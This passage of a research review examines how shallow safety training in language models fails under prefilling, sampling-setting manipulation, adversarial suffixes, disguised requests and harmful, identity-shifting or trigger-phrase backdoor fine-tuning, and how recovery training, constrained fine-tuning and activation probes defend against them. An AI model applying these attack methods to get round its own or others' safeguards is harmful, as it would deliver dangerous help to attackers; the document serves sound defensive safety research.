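The augmented model was trained on harmful beginnings of up to 100 tokens, so the tests with 5 to 80 tokens fall within its training range and only the 160-token test exceeds it. At 160 tokens, the augmented model gave harmful responses to about 22 requests, up from about 15 at 80 tokens, while the original model did so for about 158. The protection weakened only slightly outside the training range, but 160 tokens is still close to that range, since a detailed harmful answer can run to thousands of tokens.

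### Harmful beginnings of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (*Any-Depth Alignment*, 2025) tested prefilled answers of up to 2,500 tokens. To get enough harmful text, they fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's service until it complied with every request in four test sets, with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. They then prefilled the model under attack with the first part of each answer, let it write 50 more tokens, and searched those tokens for refusal phrases.

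On AdvBench, prefilling 25 tokens reduced the refusal rates of aligned models without additional protection from almost 100% to below 10%, even for gpt-oss, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 prefilled tokens.

The comparison also included versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat trained with Qi and colleagues' recovery recipe. After 100 harmful tokens, the Gemma version refused about 90% of the time. After 500, it refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, while the unmodified Gemma almost never refused. Zhang and colleagues also give a general refusal rate of about 40% for this kind of training at 500 tokens. If that is an average of the two models, the Llama version refused about a quarter of the time.

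Zhang and colleagues conclude that recovery training only moves the point of failure deeper and leads to an arms race over length. This fits the trend but understates the result on Gemma, which still broke off about half the time after a beginning of 500 tokens, five times longer than any in the original recipe. The model had apparently learned a tendency to stop harmful answers that extends well beyond the lengths it was trained on and fades gradually.

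These refusal rates can't be converted directly into the attack success rates that Qi and colleagues report. A model counts as failing to refuse here if it drifts into vague text without a refusal phrase, or if it refuses only after the fiftieth new token. A model that apologises and then continues counts as refusing.

The same paper tests whether recovery training makes models too cautious, which the six benchmarks in the original experiment did not specifically measure. The effect seems to depend on the model. On XSTest, the Gemma version refused 12.8% of harmless requests, compared with 14.0% for the unmodified model, so it showed no sign of extra caution. Zhang and colleagues found more unnecessary refusals in the Llama version, and they report that false refusals after recovery training became less predictable once a harmless answer was under way.

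### Refusing with signals the model already carries

*Any-Depth Alignment* mainly proposes a way to make a model refuse late in an answer without changing its weights. Chat models read a conversation in a fixed format that uses special markers to show whose turn it is. One marker opens the assistant's reply, and safety training mostly teaches the model to refuse immediately after it. Zhang and colleagues therefore insert this marker again in the middle of the answer.

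The first version of the method needs no training. The software pauses at regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens. It makes a temporary copy of the text so far, adds the marker and lets the model write up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the answer with that refusal. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

The second version needs no further output from the model. After inserting the marker, it reads the network's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. A simple classifier called a linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to classify the answer as harmful or harmless. Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on harmful and harmless answers cut off at various lengths. It correctly classified more than 99.5% of held-out examples across the model families they tested.

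The table gives refusal rates for Gemma-2-9B-IT after 500 harmful tokens. For comparison, it includes a method that prompts the model to judge whether its previous response was harmful, and Granite Guardian, a separate safety classifier from IBM.

| Protection | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
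| Marker, then a short continuation | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Marker, then a linear probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Asking the model | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Separate classifier | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The unmodified model almost never refused after 500 harmful tokens, but it usually did once the marker reappeared. It could still recognise that the answer was harmful and refuse, but it lacked a strong tendency to do so mid-reply, where its safety training had given it little practice. The marker recreates the position in which the model learned to refuse.

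The activations support this explanation. As answers grew longer, harmful and harmless ones became easier to tell apart at an inserted marker but harder to tell apart at the last ordinary token. In one harmful answer from Gemma, features associated with refusing were almost inactive throughout the text and became strongly active at the inserted marker. This single example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

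A model's activations can indicate that an answer is harmful even when the model does not refuse. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model with weaker safety training, the short continuation worked less well, but the probe on the activations at the marker still identified nearly all the harmful answers.

It is less certain how much of this information comes from safety training. A pretrained model also has to recognise what kind of text it is processing to predict the next word, so applying the probe to a base model would help separate the effects of pretraining and safety training. Granite Guardian did almost as well as the probe using only the text, which suggests that long harmful answers are easy to identify.

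The probe's near-perfect scores should also be treated with some caution because of its training data. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful examples and the answers in the prefilling test both came from a jailbroken GPT model, while the harmless examples came from other collections. The probe could have learned to recognise that model's style. But it also worked when Gemma wrote the harmful answers itself, cutting the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks from 76.5% to 2.0%. Style is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, and it can't explain the success of the short continuation, which uses no trained classifier.

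These results are a clear counterexample to the idea that deeper divergence predicts resistance. The method doesn't change the weights, so the model's divergence profile on ordinary harmful answers stays the same. Yet the short continuation alone raises its refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from about zero to between 79% and 94%. Low divergence at a position shows that safety training has little effect there when the text simply continues, but the model may still be able to refuse.

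Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with a copy of an open model can remove the defence's checks. The defence is therefore more useful to a company that runs its own models. They tried a simplified version on Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface, without access to the activations, and refusal rates rose to at least 90% at every length.

### Decoding manipulation

An attacker who changes only the sampling settings relies on the model making a mistake. In Qi and colleagues' version of this attack, the attacker changes one setting at a time, trying 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p. Each value produces one response, for a total of 49 per request. A scorer picks the most harmful response, and the attack succeeds if that response is harmful. As in the prefilling test, the model had no system prompt.

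On HEx-PHI, the attack's success rate was 54.9% against Llama-2-7B-Chat and 11.3% against the augmented model. On MaliciousInstruct, the test set from the paper that introduced the attack, the rates were 84.3% and 1.0%.

Scoring only the worst response makes small risks count for a lot. If each response is harmful with probability q, and the responses are independent, the chance that at least one of 49 is harmful is

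$$1-(1-q)^{49}$$

With q at 2%, the chance over 49 responses is 63%. If the model recovered from 95% of its harmful beginnings, q would fall to 0.1% and the chance to about 5%.

The usual sampling settings can hide such small risks. In their other tests, Qi and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 0.6. If the first word of a refusal has a probability of 70%, it exceeds that limit by itself, so the software can't choose any other word. A model that gives harmful openings a 2% chance could then produce none in an ordinary test, but looser settings would make them possible again.

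Running the same calculation backwards shows how large an improvement the measured rates imply. If all HEx-PHI requests were equally risky, a success rate of 54.9% over 49 responses would correspond to a 1.6% chance per response, and 11.3% to about 0.24%, a fall of about 85%. On MaliciousInstruct, the chance per response would have fallen by more than 99%. In the five-token prefilling test, harmful responses fell by 93%. The same reduction in the original model's per-response risk on HEx-PHI would give a success rate of about 5%, less than half the 11.3% that Qi and colleagues measured.

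Differences between requests could explain the gap. A model may treat some of the milder HEx-PHI requests as acceptable and give harmful answers to them at almost any setting, in which case the ability to recover from a bad opening won't help. The responses are also not fully independent, because many of the 49 settings are restrictive and produce similar text. These estimates are therefore rough.

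The drop in attack success also has two possible causes. The augmented model may recover after a harmful opening, or it may produce fewer harmful openings, since half of its safety training consisted of ordinary refusals. To separate these effects, one would have to count how many sampled responses began harmfully and how many of those the model then broke off.

### Adversarial suffixes and disguised requests

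Adversarial suffixes are a harder test than prefilling because the attacker searches for text that works against a particular model. Qi and colleagues ran this search separately for the original and the augmented model. Because the search sometimes fails, they ran it ten times for each model and averaged the three most successful runs, which shows roughly what a persistent attacker could achieve. They also tried three attacks that use unusual kinds of input.

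| Attack and test set | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Augmented model |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Code Attack | 82.5% | 53.5% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 4.0% | 0% |
| Self-Cipher | 0% | 0% |

The suffix attack still worked on nearly a fifth of requests after the deeper training. This suggests that suffixes do more than produce an agreeable opening, since otherwise the augmented model should have resisted them about as well as it resisted prefilling. A suffix stays in the context for every later token, so a successful one may also make the model less likely to recover. The search can select suffixes with this effect even though its objective is a particular opening.

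Code Attack presents a harmful request as a programming task. The augmented model still failed on more than half of these requests, which fits the warning from Qi and colleagues that depth does not address every weakness. The other two attacks were Jailbreak Chat, a collection of prompts that internet users had shared, and Self-Cipher, one of a family of attacks that use coded communication. They rarely or never worked on the original model, so they provide little evidence about deeper training.

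*Any-Depth Alignment* independently tests recovery training on 50 requests from AdvBench. The training reduced the success rate of suffix attacks from 72% to 34% on Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 56% to 18% on Gemma-2-9B-IT. Both results agree with the original finding that the training helps but leaves a substantial weakness.

The two models differed much more on three attacks that rewrite the request in natural language. On Llama, the success rates fell from 18–58% before recovery training to 2–6% after it. On Gemma, they were 92%, 70% and 88% before the training, and 94%, 60% and 78% after it. Each attack therefore still succeeded most of the time on the version of Gemma that stopped about 90% of harmful answers after a 100-token prefill.

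Failure to recognise the harm can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker into answers that the unmodified Gemma model wrote under the same three attacks, the recovery-trained model often refused, and the attacks' success rates fell to 6%, 26% and 34%. It could therefore identify most of these answers as harmful once they were under way. Recovery training had apparently taught it to break off after a harmful beginning that followed a plain request, but this carried over poorly to requests in a misleading context. At least for this model, resistance to prefilling is therefore a poor guide to resistance to rewritten requests.

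### What could explain the augmented model's resistance

The extra training raised the divergence at late positions, gave the model practice at breaking off harmful answers, and added more ordinary refusals. Any of these could explain the model's resistance.

Ordinary refusals seem to be neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to prefilling. Qi and colleagues trained one version of their model without them, so every safety example contained a harmful beginning. Prefilling succeeded against this version in 0.3% of cases with five prefilled tokens and 5.2% with 160, slightly less often than against the standard augmented model. Lyu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary refusals alone left their model highly vulnerable to prefilling. Ordinary refusals could still help against decoding manipulation, because a model that opens more reliably with a refusal has to recover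 from fewer harmful beginnings.

Training on the same task explains the prefilling results well. The safety recovery examples taught the model to stop after reading part of a harmful answer, and the test requires it to do the same with new requests and new harmful text.

The improvements on other attacks also broadly fit this explanation. Recovery training removed between 92% and 94% of the successful attacks when Qi and colleagues prefilled 5 to 40 tokens, and 86% at 160 tokens. It removed 50% of successful suffix attacks on HEx-PHI and 71% on AdvBench, and 35% of successful Code Attacks. The training mostly helped less against attacks that look less like its examples. An exception was decoding manipulation on MaliciousInstruct, where the success rate fell by 99%. Suffix attacks also adapt to the model they target, which would weaken almost any defence.

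It is harder to say what divergence adds to this explanation, because the prefilling test and the divergence profile use the same harmful answers. If training makes the model more likely to refuse after the first 20 tokens of an answer, the divergence at the next position will usually rise, and a 20-token prefill will succeed less often. We should expect the two measurements to agree because they record the same change, though their agreement does confirm that the higher profile partly reflects refusals.

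A better test would separate the effect of divergence from that of practice at recovering. Bach and colleagues came close with a decoding experiment that sharply raised divergence without additional practice, and prefilling almost stopped working. This favours divergence as a predictor, unless the intervention damaged the text. *Any-Depth Alignment* achieves strong resistance to prefilling without changing the divergence profile, so deeper divergence can't be necessary for such resistance.

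Researchers could also test for the relationship within a single model. Divergence after the first 20 tokens will vary across harmful answers. If it predicts resistance, prefilling should fail most often on the answers with the highest divergence. The published results cannot show this because they average over all the answers. This test would need no new training and would be more informative than comparing two averages, especially if researchers also measured how much of the divergence came from tokens that begin a refusal.

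### Newer open-weight models

The original experiments used models from 2023 and early 2024, and safety training has changed since then. The largest test of newer models, in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), covered 50 open-weight models from six providers, including versions of Llama 4, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7. Prefilling could produce harmful responses from all of them.

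Their main test set contains 179 clearly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For most of the large models they highlight, nearly every request succeeded with at least one prefill. The most resistant of these models, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, still failed on 75% of requests. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

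Struppek and colleagues found that the safety training of recent open models has not removed the weakness that Qi and colleagues described. Reasoning models resisted generic prefills somewhat better, but prefills adapted to a particular model overcame much of this advantage. The study did not measure depth, so it doesn't show whether the more resistant models had higher divergence at late positions.

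The rates close to 100% are not comparable with the 57.0% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the attacker had up to 115 attempts at each request and needed only one to succeed. However, an attempt counted as a success only if two separate safety classifiers both rated the response as strongly helpful to the attacker. As a control, Struppek and colleagues sent each request 115 times without a prefill. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests, while most of the other large models did so for considerably fewer. Repetition alone can therefore draw harmful responses from a weakly protected model, and prefilling made the others vulnerable too.

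Repeated attempts would also make the augmented model look less secure. With one response per request, attacks using a 40-token prefill succeeded 4.5% of the time. If every attempt at every request had an independent 4.5% chance, 115 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, since the successful attacks may be concentrated in a few requests, but a low single-response rate is still weak evidence that the model would resist an attacker who can keep trying.

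### Prefilling through commercial services

Companies that run their own models can refuse to accept prefilled text. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an earlier Anthropic help page for developers, recommended prefilling to skip introductory remarks, enforce a data format or keep a character consistent in role play.

Claude 4.6 and later models no longer support prefilling, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), an update notice from Agno, a company that makes software for building AI agents. The notice covers access through Amazon and Google as well as directly through Anthropic.

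Some models also restrict decoding manipulation. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released on October 7, 2026, can return an error if they contain a prefill or set the temperature, top-k or top-p. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts non-default values for these sampling settings, since the same notes mention requests to it that use them. The notes do not present the changes as safety measures, and other companies set their own rules.

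If a provider blocks prefilling and changes to sampling settings, outside customers can't carry out either attack in its simple form, however shallow the model's safety training is. They can still send the same request many times or search for a wording that works. People who download an open-weight model can prefill its responses, choose any sampling settings and switch off checks that run alongside the model, so any lasting resistance has to come from the weights.

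## Does deeper divergence predict resistance to harmful fine-tuning?

Deeper divergence predicts resistance to fine-tuning attacks much less well than resistance to prefilling. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and the augmented model on the same 100 harmful examples. Llama-2-7B-Chat then gave fully harmful responses to 88.9% of test requests, and the augmented model to 55.2%. The augmented model's advantage was smaller on other attacks, and on one it disappeared when training started more gradually. Constrained fine-tuning limits how much training can change the opening tokens. It kept the rate after training on harmful examples at 4.6% without any deeper safety training, but it works only if the defender controls the fine-tuning.

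### What happens in the first few steps

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the next token of the training example. An aligned model gives the start of a harmful answer a very low probability, so the loss is highest there. If the first token has a probability of 0.001 and a token in the middle of the answer has a probability of 0.5, their losses are about 6.9 and 0.7.

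Qi and colleagues recorded the loss at each token position while they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples from the earlier paper by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. The loss and the gradient, which determines how much each token changes the weights, were both much higher over the first few tokens than later on. After a few training steps, the divergence between the fine-tuned and the aligned model was also much higher at the first few tokens than afterwards.

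The model stopped refusing just as quickly. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before fine-tuning to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Each step used 64 examples, so six steps amounted to fewer than four passes over the data. The full attack made 25 passes and ended at 88.9%, so nearly all of the increase came in the first six steps.

These measurements fit the idea that an attacker only has to change the opening tokens, but don't prove it. A harmful answer can be hundreds of tokens long, so even if each later token has a small gradient, together they may change the weights as much as the opening tokens do. Qi and colleagues wrote in their 2024 preprint that shallow safety training was "likely also an underlying driver" of fine-tuning attacks. The published version drops "likely", although it reports the same success rates. A stronger test would be to hold the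 model's probabilities for the opening tokens steady during fine-tuning and check whether the refusals survive.

Harmless fine-tuning also does most of its damage early. Qi and colleagues trained the same model on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, and on SQL Create Context, which pairs questions with database queries. After ten steps, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% on Samsum and to 13.6% on the SQL data. After more than 600 steps, it reached only 25.5% and 14.9%. Qi and colleagues suspect that a mismatch in opening phrases causes the damage, which fits the finding that the gradient was again largest at the opening tokens on both datasets.

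### Fine-tuning the augmented model

Qi and colleagues tested both models with three attacks. The first used the 100 harmful examples. The second, identity shifting, used 100 examples that teach the model to describe itself as completely obedient and to begin every answer by agreeing. The third, a backdoor attack, combined 100 refusals with 100 harmful answers to requests containing a secret trigger phrase, so that the model appears safe until someone uses the phrase. They also fine-tuned both models on three harmless datasets: Samsum, the SQL data and GSM8K's school mathematics problems.

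They ran each test both with the full learning rate from the start and with warm-up, a common practice in which the rate rises gradually, here over the first ten steps. The learning rate controls the size of each update. The table gives the attack success rates on HEx-PHI after training, with the trigger phrase included for the backdoor attack.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Augmented model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm-up | Augmented model, warm-up |
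|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 51.5% |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 44.8% | 37.0% |
| Backdoor | 90.9% | 80.0% | 80.5% | 83.6% |
| Samsum | 23.4% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 0.6% |
| SQL Create Context | 15.4% | 3.8% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 0.9% | 2.9% | 0.9% |

Without warm-up, the augmented model did better on every dataset, but Qi and colleagues claim only "slightly better durability" and say it remains vulnerable to harmful data. Deeper training lowered the success rate of fine-tuning attacks with harmful examples by 38%, compared with more than 90% for short prefill attacks. An attacker with 100 examples could still get fully harmful responses to more than half of requests.

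The augmented model's advantage looks more impressive on harmless data, but much of it may come from the model's ability to withstand an abrupt start to training, which a developer can easily avoid with warm-up. On Samsum, the augmented model's rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Warm-up alone brought Llama-2-7B-Chat down to 3.8% on Samsum and 3.3% on the SQL data, and the model learned both tasks just as well. With warm-up, the augmented model still had the lower rate on all three harmless datasets, but only by about 6 to 11 of the 330 requests.

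The effect of warm-up is consistent with the finding that fine-tuning on harmless data does its damage in the first few steps. But smaller updates early in training protect the model's predictions at every token position, so the effect doesn't show that the opening tokens are responsible.

On harmful examples, warm-up made no difference to Llama-2-7B-Chat, presumably because 25 passes over the data leave enough time after the first ten steps to undo the refusals. The augmented model kept its advantage of about 38 percentage points, which is the best evidence that deeper training helps against harmful fine-tuning. On identity shifting, warm-up reduced the advantage from 26 points to 8. On the backdoor attack, the augmented model did three points worse than the original. Differences of a few points may be due to chance, since repeated runs of the same attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat had standard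 deviations of one to two points.

It is also uncertain whether depth explains the gain on harmful examples, because Qi and colleagues did not attack a copy of the model given the same extra training without the harmful beginnings.

The table shows only the end of each attack, so it can't show whether deeper training slows an attack down. Llama-2-7B-Chat had lost most of its refusals after four steps. If the augmented model took forty steps to reach the same point, deeper training would make an attack take more work even if both models ended up equally harmful.

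### A loss that protects the opening tokens

For constrained fine-tuning, Qi and colleagues replaced the ordinary loss with this one:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of a training answer, $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{aligned}}$ is the same model before fine-tuning. The function $\sigma$ again converts log-odds to a probability. The weight $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at each position.

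The gradient shows more clearly how the loss works. At each position, it equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the factor by which fine-tuning has changed the probability of the training token. At the start it is 1, so the multiplier is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. As the token becomes more probable, the multiplier shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster.

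Qi and colleagues set the weight to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for all later ones. Suppose training has made a token ten times as probable as it was in the aligned model. The multiplier is then 0.48 at the first position. At positions two to five it is about 0.02, so the token has almost no further influence. After the fifth position it is still 0.89, so training can continue almost normally.

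The constraint mainly weakens the training signal, and it provides no example refusals to restore those the model loses. Qi and colleagues prove that when the constraint's weight is very large, the loss is lowest only if the model exactly matches the aligned model's distribution. But the proof assumes that every token in the vocabulary could appear next in the training data. Real datasets usually have one answer per request, so the guarantee doesn't cover tokens that never appear in the answers. Training on later tokens can also change the model's predictions for the opening tokens, because all positions share the same parameters.

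Qi and colleagues also derive the loss from a reinforcement learning objective that includes per-token divergence. The objective rewards the model for learning the new task and subtracts, at each position, $\beta_t$ times the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and aligned models. To turn this into a loss for ordinary training data, they assume that each token in the data is preferable to what the aligned model would write on average. Then, using algebra similar to DPO's, they drop a term that can't be negative, which leaves a bound on the objective. On this interpretation, the position weights determine how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the aligned model at each position.

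### How well constrained fine-tuning works

Constrained fine-tuning reduced the success rates of all three attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, to 4.6% for harmful examples, 8.1% for identity shifting and 10.9% for the backdoor with its trigger. On Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the rates were 1.9%, 9.1% and 1.9%, compared with 82% to 84% after standard fine-tuning.

Most of the harmless training still worked under constrained fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 50.1 on Samsum summaries, measured by word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 51.7 under standard fine-tuning. Its SQL score was 98.5, compared with 99.1. The difference was larger in mathematics. Standard fine-tuning raised accuracy on GSM8K from 25.5% to 41.7%, while constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, losing about a quarter of the improvement. Gemma's scores on the three tasks did not drop beyond normal variation.

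Qi and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with the same weight at every position, to check whether the opening tokens needed special treatment. The table gives attack success rates for the three attacks and task scores for the three harmless datasets.

| Position weights | Harmful examples | Identity shifting | Backdoor | Samsum score | SQL score | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
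| Strong at the opening, weak later | 4.6% | 8.1% | 10.9% | 50.1 | 98.5 | 37.4 |
| 0.1 everywhere | 86.2% | 41.6% | 74.4% | 51.7 | 99.1 | 39.4 |
| 0.5 everywhere | 7.2% | 17.1% | 24.3% | 49.8 | 98.6 | 34.8 |
| 2 everywhere | 0.5% | 3.4% | 1.4% | 42.5 | 92.6 | 2.1 |

A weight of 0.1 on every token protected the model little more than warm-up alone. A weight of 2 on every token gave the best protection, but after mathematics training the model solved only 2.1% of the GSM8K problems, far fewer than before fine-tuning. Any fine-tuning attack will fail if the model can hardly learn anything, so a defence is useful only if it still lets harmless training work.

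Concentrating the constraint on the opening tokens balanced safety and task performance modestly better than a medium weight everywhere. With a weight of 0.5 at every position, fine-tuning on harmful examples led to an attack success rate of only 7.2%, and the task scores were fairly close. The comparison shows that protecting five positions can be enough, but not that they must be the first five. A stricter test would put strong weights on five later positions and leave the opening tokens unconstrained.

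#### Why the constraint needs a slow start

The main results for constrained fine-tuning use warm-up, while the standard fine-tuning results beside them do not. This difference matters because the multiplier is 1 at the first step, so training starts with the unconstrained gradient, and a few such steps are enough to break Llama-2-7B-Chat's refusals. With warm-up, the early updates are smaller, and the constraint takes effect before they have done much damage.

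Qi and colleagues separated the two effects and repeated the tests on the augmented model. The table shows the attack success rates after constrained fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Augmented model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm-up | Augmented model, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful examples | 29.1% | 9.4% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Identity shifting | 69.6% | 28.8% | 8.1% | 3.0% |
| Backdoor | 9.7% | 16.4% | 10.9% | 12.7% |
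| Samsum | 23.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| SQL Create Context | 2.0% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, warm-up alone reduced the success rate of the identity-shifting attack from 79.5% to 44.8%, the constraint alone reduced it to 69.6%, and the two together reduced it to 8.1%. Against the backdoor attack, the constraint provided nearly all of the protection. On Samsum, the constraint had almost no effect without warm-up, and warm-up alone was nearly as effective as both together.

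Qi and colleagues conclude that most of the safety improvement comes from the constraint. This fits the results for harmful examples and the backdoor, but not those for the harmless datasets, where a gradual start already prevents most of the damage.

### Why deeper training adds so little

The fine-tuning results support the view that refusals depend heavily on the opening tokens, but they are much weaker evidence that deeper training is the remedy. A model with a shallow divergence profile kept its refusals when Qi and colleagues protected its opening tokens during fine-tuning, while the augmented model, which had a deeper profile, lost most of its refusals under standard fine-tuning. Depth was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance in these experiments.

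Recovery training changes the model before an attack, and an attacker can then train the augmented model with any loss. Constrained fine-tuning changes the attack itself, because the attacker has to use the loss that the provider has chosen. This makes the model easier to defend, so the comparison between the two methods isn't like-for-like.

Qi and colleagues found no consistent improvement from combining deeper training with the constraint. With warm-up, the combination did better on identity shifting, slightly worse on the backdoor and about the same on harmful examples, where the difference was two requests out of 330. One possible reason is that the constraint's position weight is only 0.1 after the fifth token, so it does little to stop harmful fine-tuning from removing the augmented model's ability to recover later in an answer.

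Constrained fine-tuning may have a weakness, because the same weights leave later tokens free to change. A customer could teach the model to continue harmful answers even if it still refuses at the start. The attack success rates in the table come from ordinary requests, so they don't show how the model would respond to a prefill that begins a harmful answer. To cover both fine-tuning and prefill attacks, a provider would have to test the fine-tuned model with such prefills, and perhaps also constrain tokens that start a refusal later in the response.

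Token position may also be the wrong explanation for why fine-tuning removes refusals so easily. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on building safety into pretraining, lists several others. In one, safety depends on a small fraction of the model's neurons. In another, a single direction in the model's internal activations controls whether it refuses. In a third, aligned models tend to return towards their pretrained behaviour because alignment uses so little data compared with pretraining.

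If one internal signal controls refusals throughout a response, recovery training could teach the model to use that signal at many positions without making it harder to remove. A small change to the weights would then stop refusals at the fiftieth token as well as at the first. The divergence profile would not reveal this, because it shows where predictions have changed but not how many separate mechanisms produce the change. No one has shown that this happened in the augmented model, but it would explain why recovery training helped so much more against prefilling than against harmful fine-tuning.

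Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals without removing the information behind them. Their linear probe, which detects harmful answers from a model's activations, kept working after harmful fine-tuning. A provider could therefore use such a probe to stop harmful answers from a model that no longer refuses.

### Constrained fine-tuning on newer models

An independent test found weaker protection on newer models. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared constrained fine-tuning with other defences, including one of their own. They trained on 5,000 examples, of which 500 were harmful and the rest came from an ordinary task. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, to classify the responses. The table gives the attack success rates on two sets of harmful requests when the ordinary task was GSM8K.

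| Model | StrongREJECT, standard | StrongREJECT, constrained | HarmBench, standard | HarmBench, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% | 10.9% | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.5% | 61.3% | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 63.3% | 13.1% | 77.0% | 34.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 89.5% | 26.5% | 86.0% | 42.5% |

The constraint helped in every case, but it left the models far less safe than in the original experiment. The result also depended strongly on the test. For Qwen, constrained fine-tuning looked effective on StrongREJECT and nearly useless on HarmBench. The constraint also prevented Qwen from learning the mathematics task, where its accuracy stayed at about 56%, while standard fine-tuning raised it to 82%. The other three models learned the task about as well with the constraint as without it.

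The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights rather than the whole model, and a different judge. They also made about 7,500 updates in small batches, whereas the attack with 100 harmful examples in the original experiment took about 50. With more updates, training on the weakly constrained later tokens can do more to change the model's predictions for the opening tokens, because both depend on the same weights. Wang and colleagues may also have put less effort into tuning constrained fine-tuning, because they were proposing a competing method.

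Their own method protects particular tokens instead of particular positions. To find these tokens, they compared Qwen2.5-7B with its aligned version on safe responses to harmful requests, and selected the 50 tokens whose probability rose most, on average, after alignment. The top ten included "I", "cannot" and "but". Making these tokens more likely in the base model reduced its attack success rate on JailbreakBench, another test, from 33.5% to 0.5%. Doing the same with random tokens had no such effect.

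During fine-tuning, the method keeps the model's predictions for these tokens close to those of the aligned model throughout the answer. In the tests with GSM8K, this reduced the HarmBench success rate to 29.5% on Qwen, 0% on Llama 3.1, 4.0% on Llama 3.2 and 14.5% on Gemma, with little loss in math performance.

Deeper safety training might still help with one part of the method. When the training answer is harmful, the aligned model predicts tokens after harmful text, which can weaken its tendency to refuse and make it a poor reference for the model being trained. Wang and colleagues therefore blended in predictions that the aligned model made without seeing the user's request. In a test with news classification as the ordinary task, this step alone reduced the HarmBench success rate from 51.5% to 10.5%. An aligned model that already recovered well after harmful text might be a better reference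 without this correction, but it would first need training on recovery examples.

### When the attacker controls the training

Constrained fine-tuning can protect a model only while the provider controls the training process, as companies do when they offer fine-tuning as a service. Qi and colleagues describe this as a more restricted setting than one in which the attacker has the weights. Anyone who downloads an open model, including the Llama and Gemma models in these experiments, can fine-tune it with the ordinary loss instead and choose whether to use warm-up.

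Even a provider in full control can't assume that every attack will work by changing the opening tokens. This loss would do little to resist an attack that left them largely unchanged. Researchers have since tested a wider range of fine-tuning attacks. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for open-weight models, found that the most severe attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get around refusals. *TamperBench* also found that defences built into a model during alignment were "largely unsuccessful under systematic stress testing". Recovery training is a defence of this general kind, although its results depend on the particular method.

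The same tests compared pretrained models with their post-trained versions. The two may differ in how well they resist tampering, but not in the same direction for Llama 3 and Qwen3. Moving a model away from its base version therefore doesn't reliably make its safety harder to remove.

Claims that defences resist fine-tuning have often failed when others repeated the tests. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that developers reported that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best defences lasted only several hundred when outside researchers attacked them.

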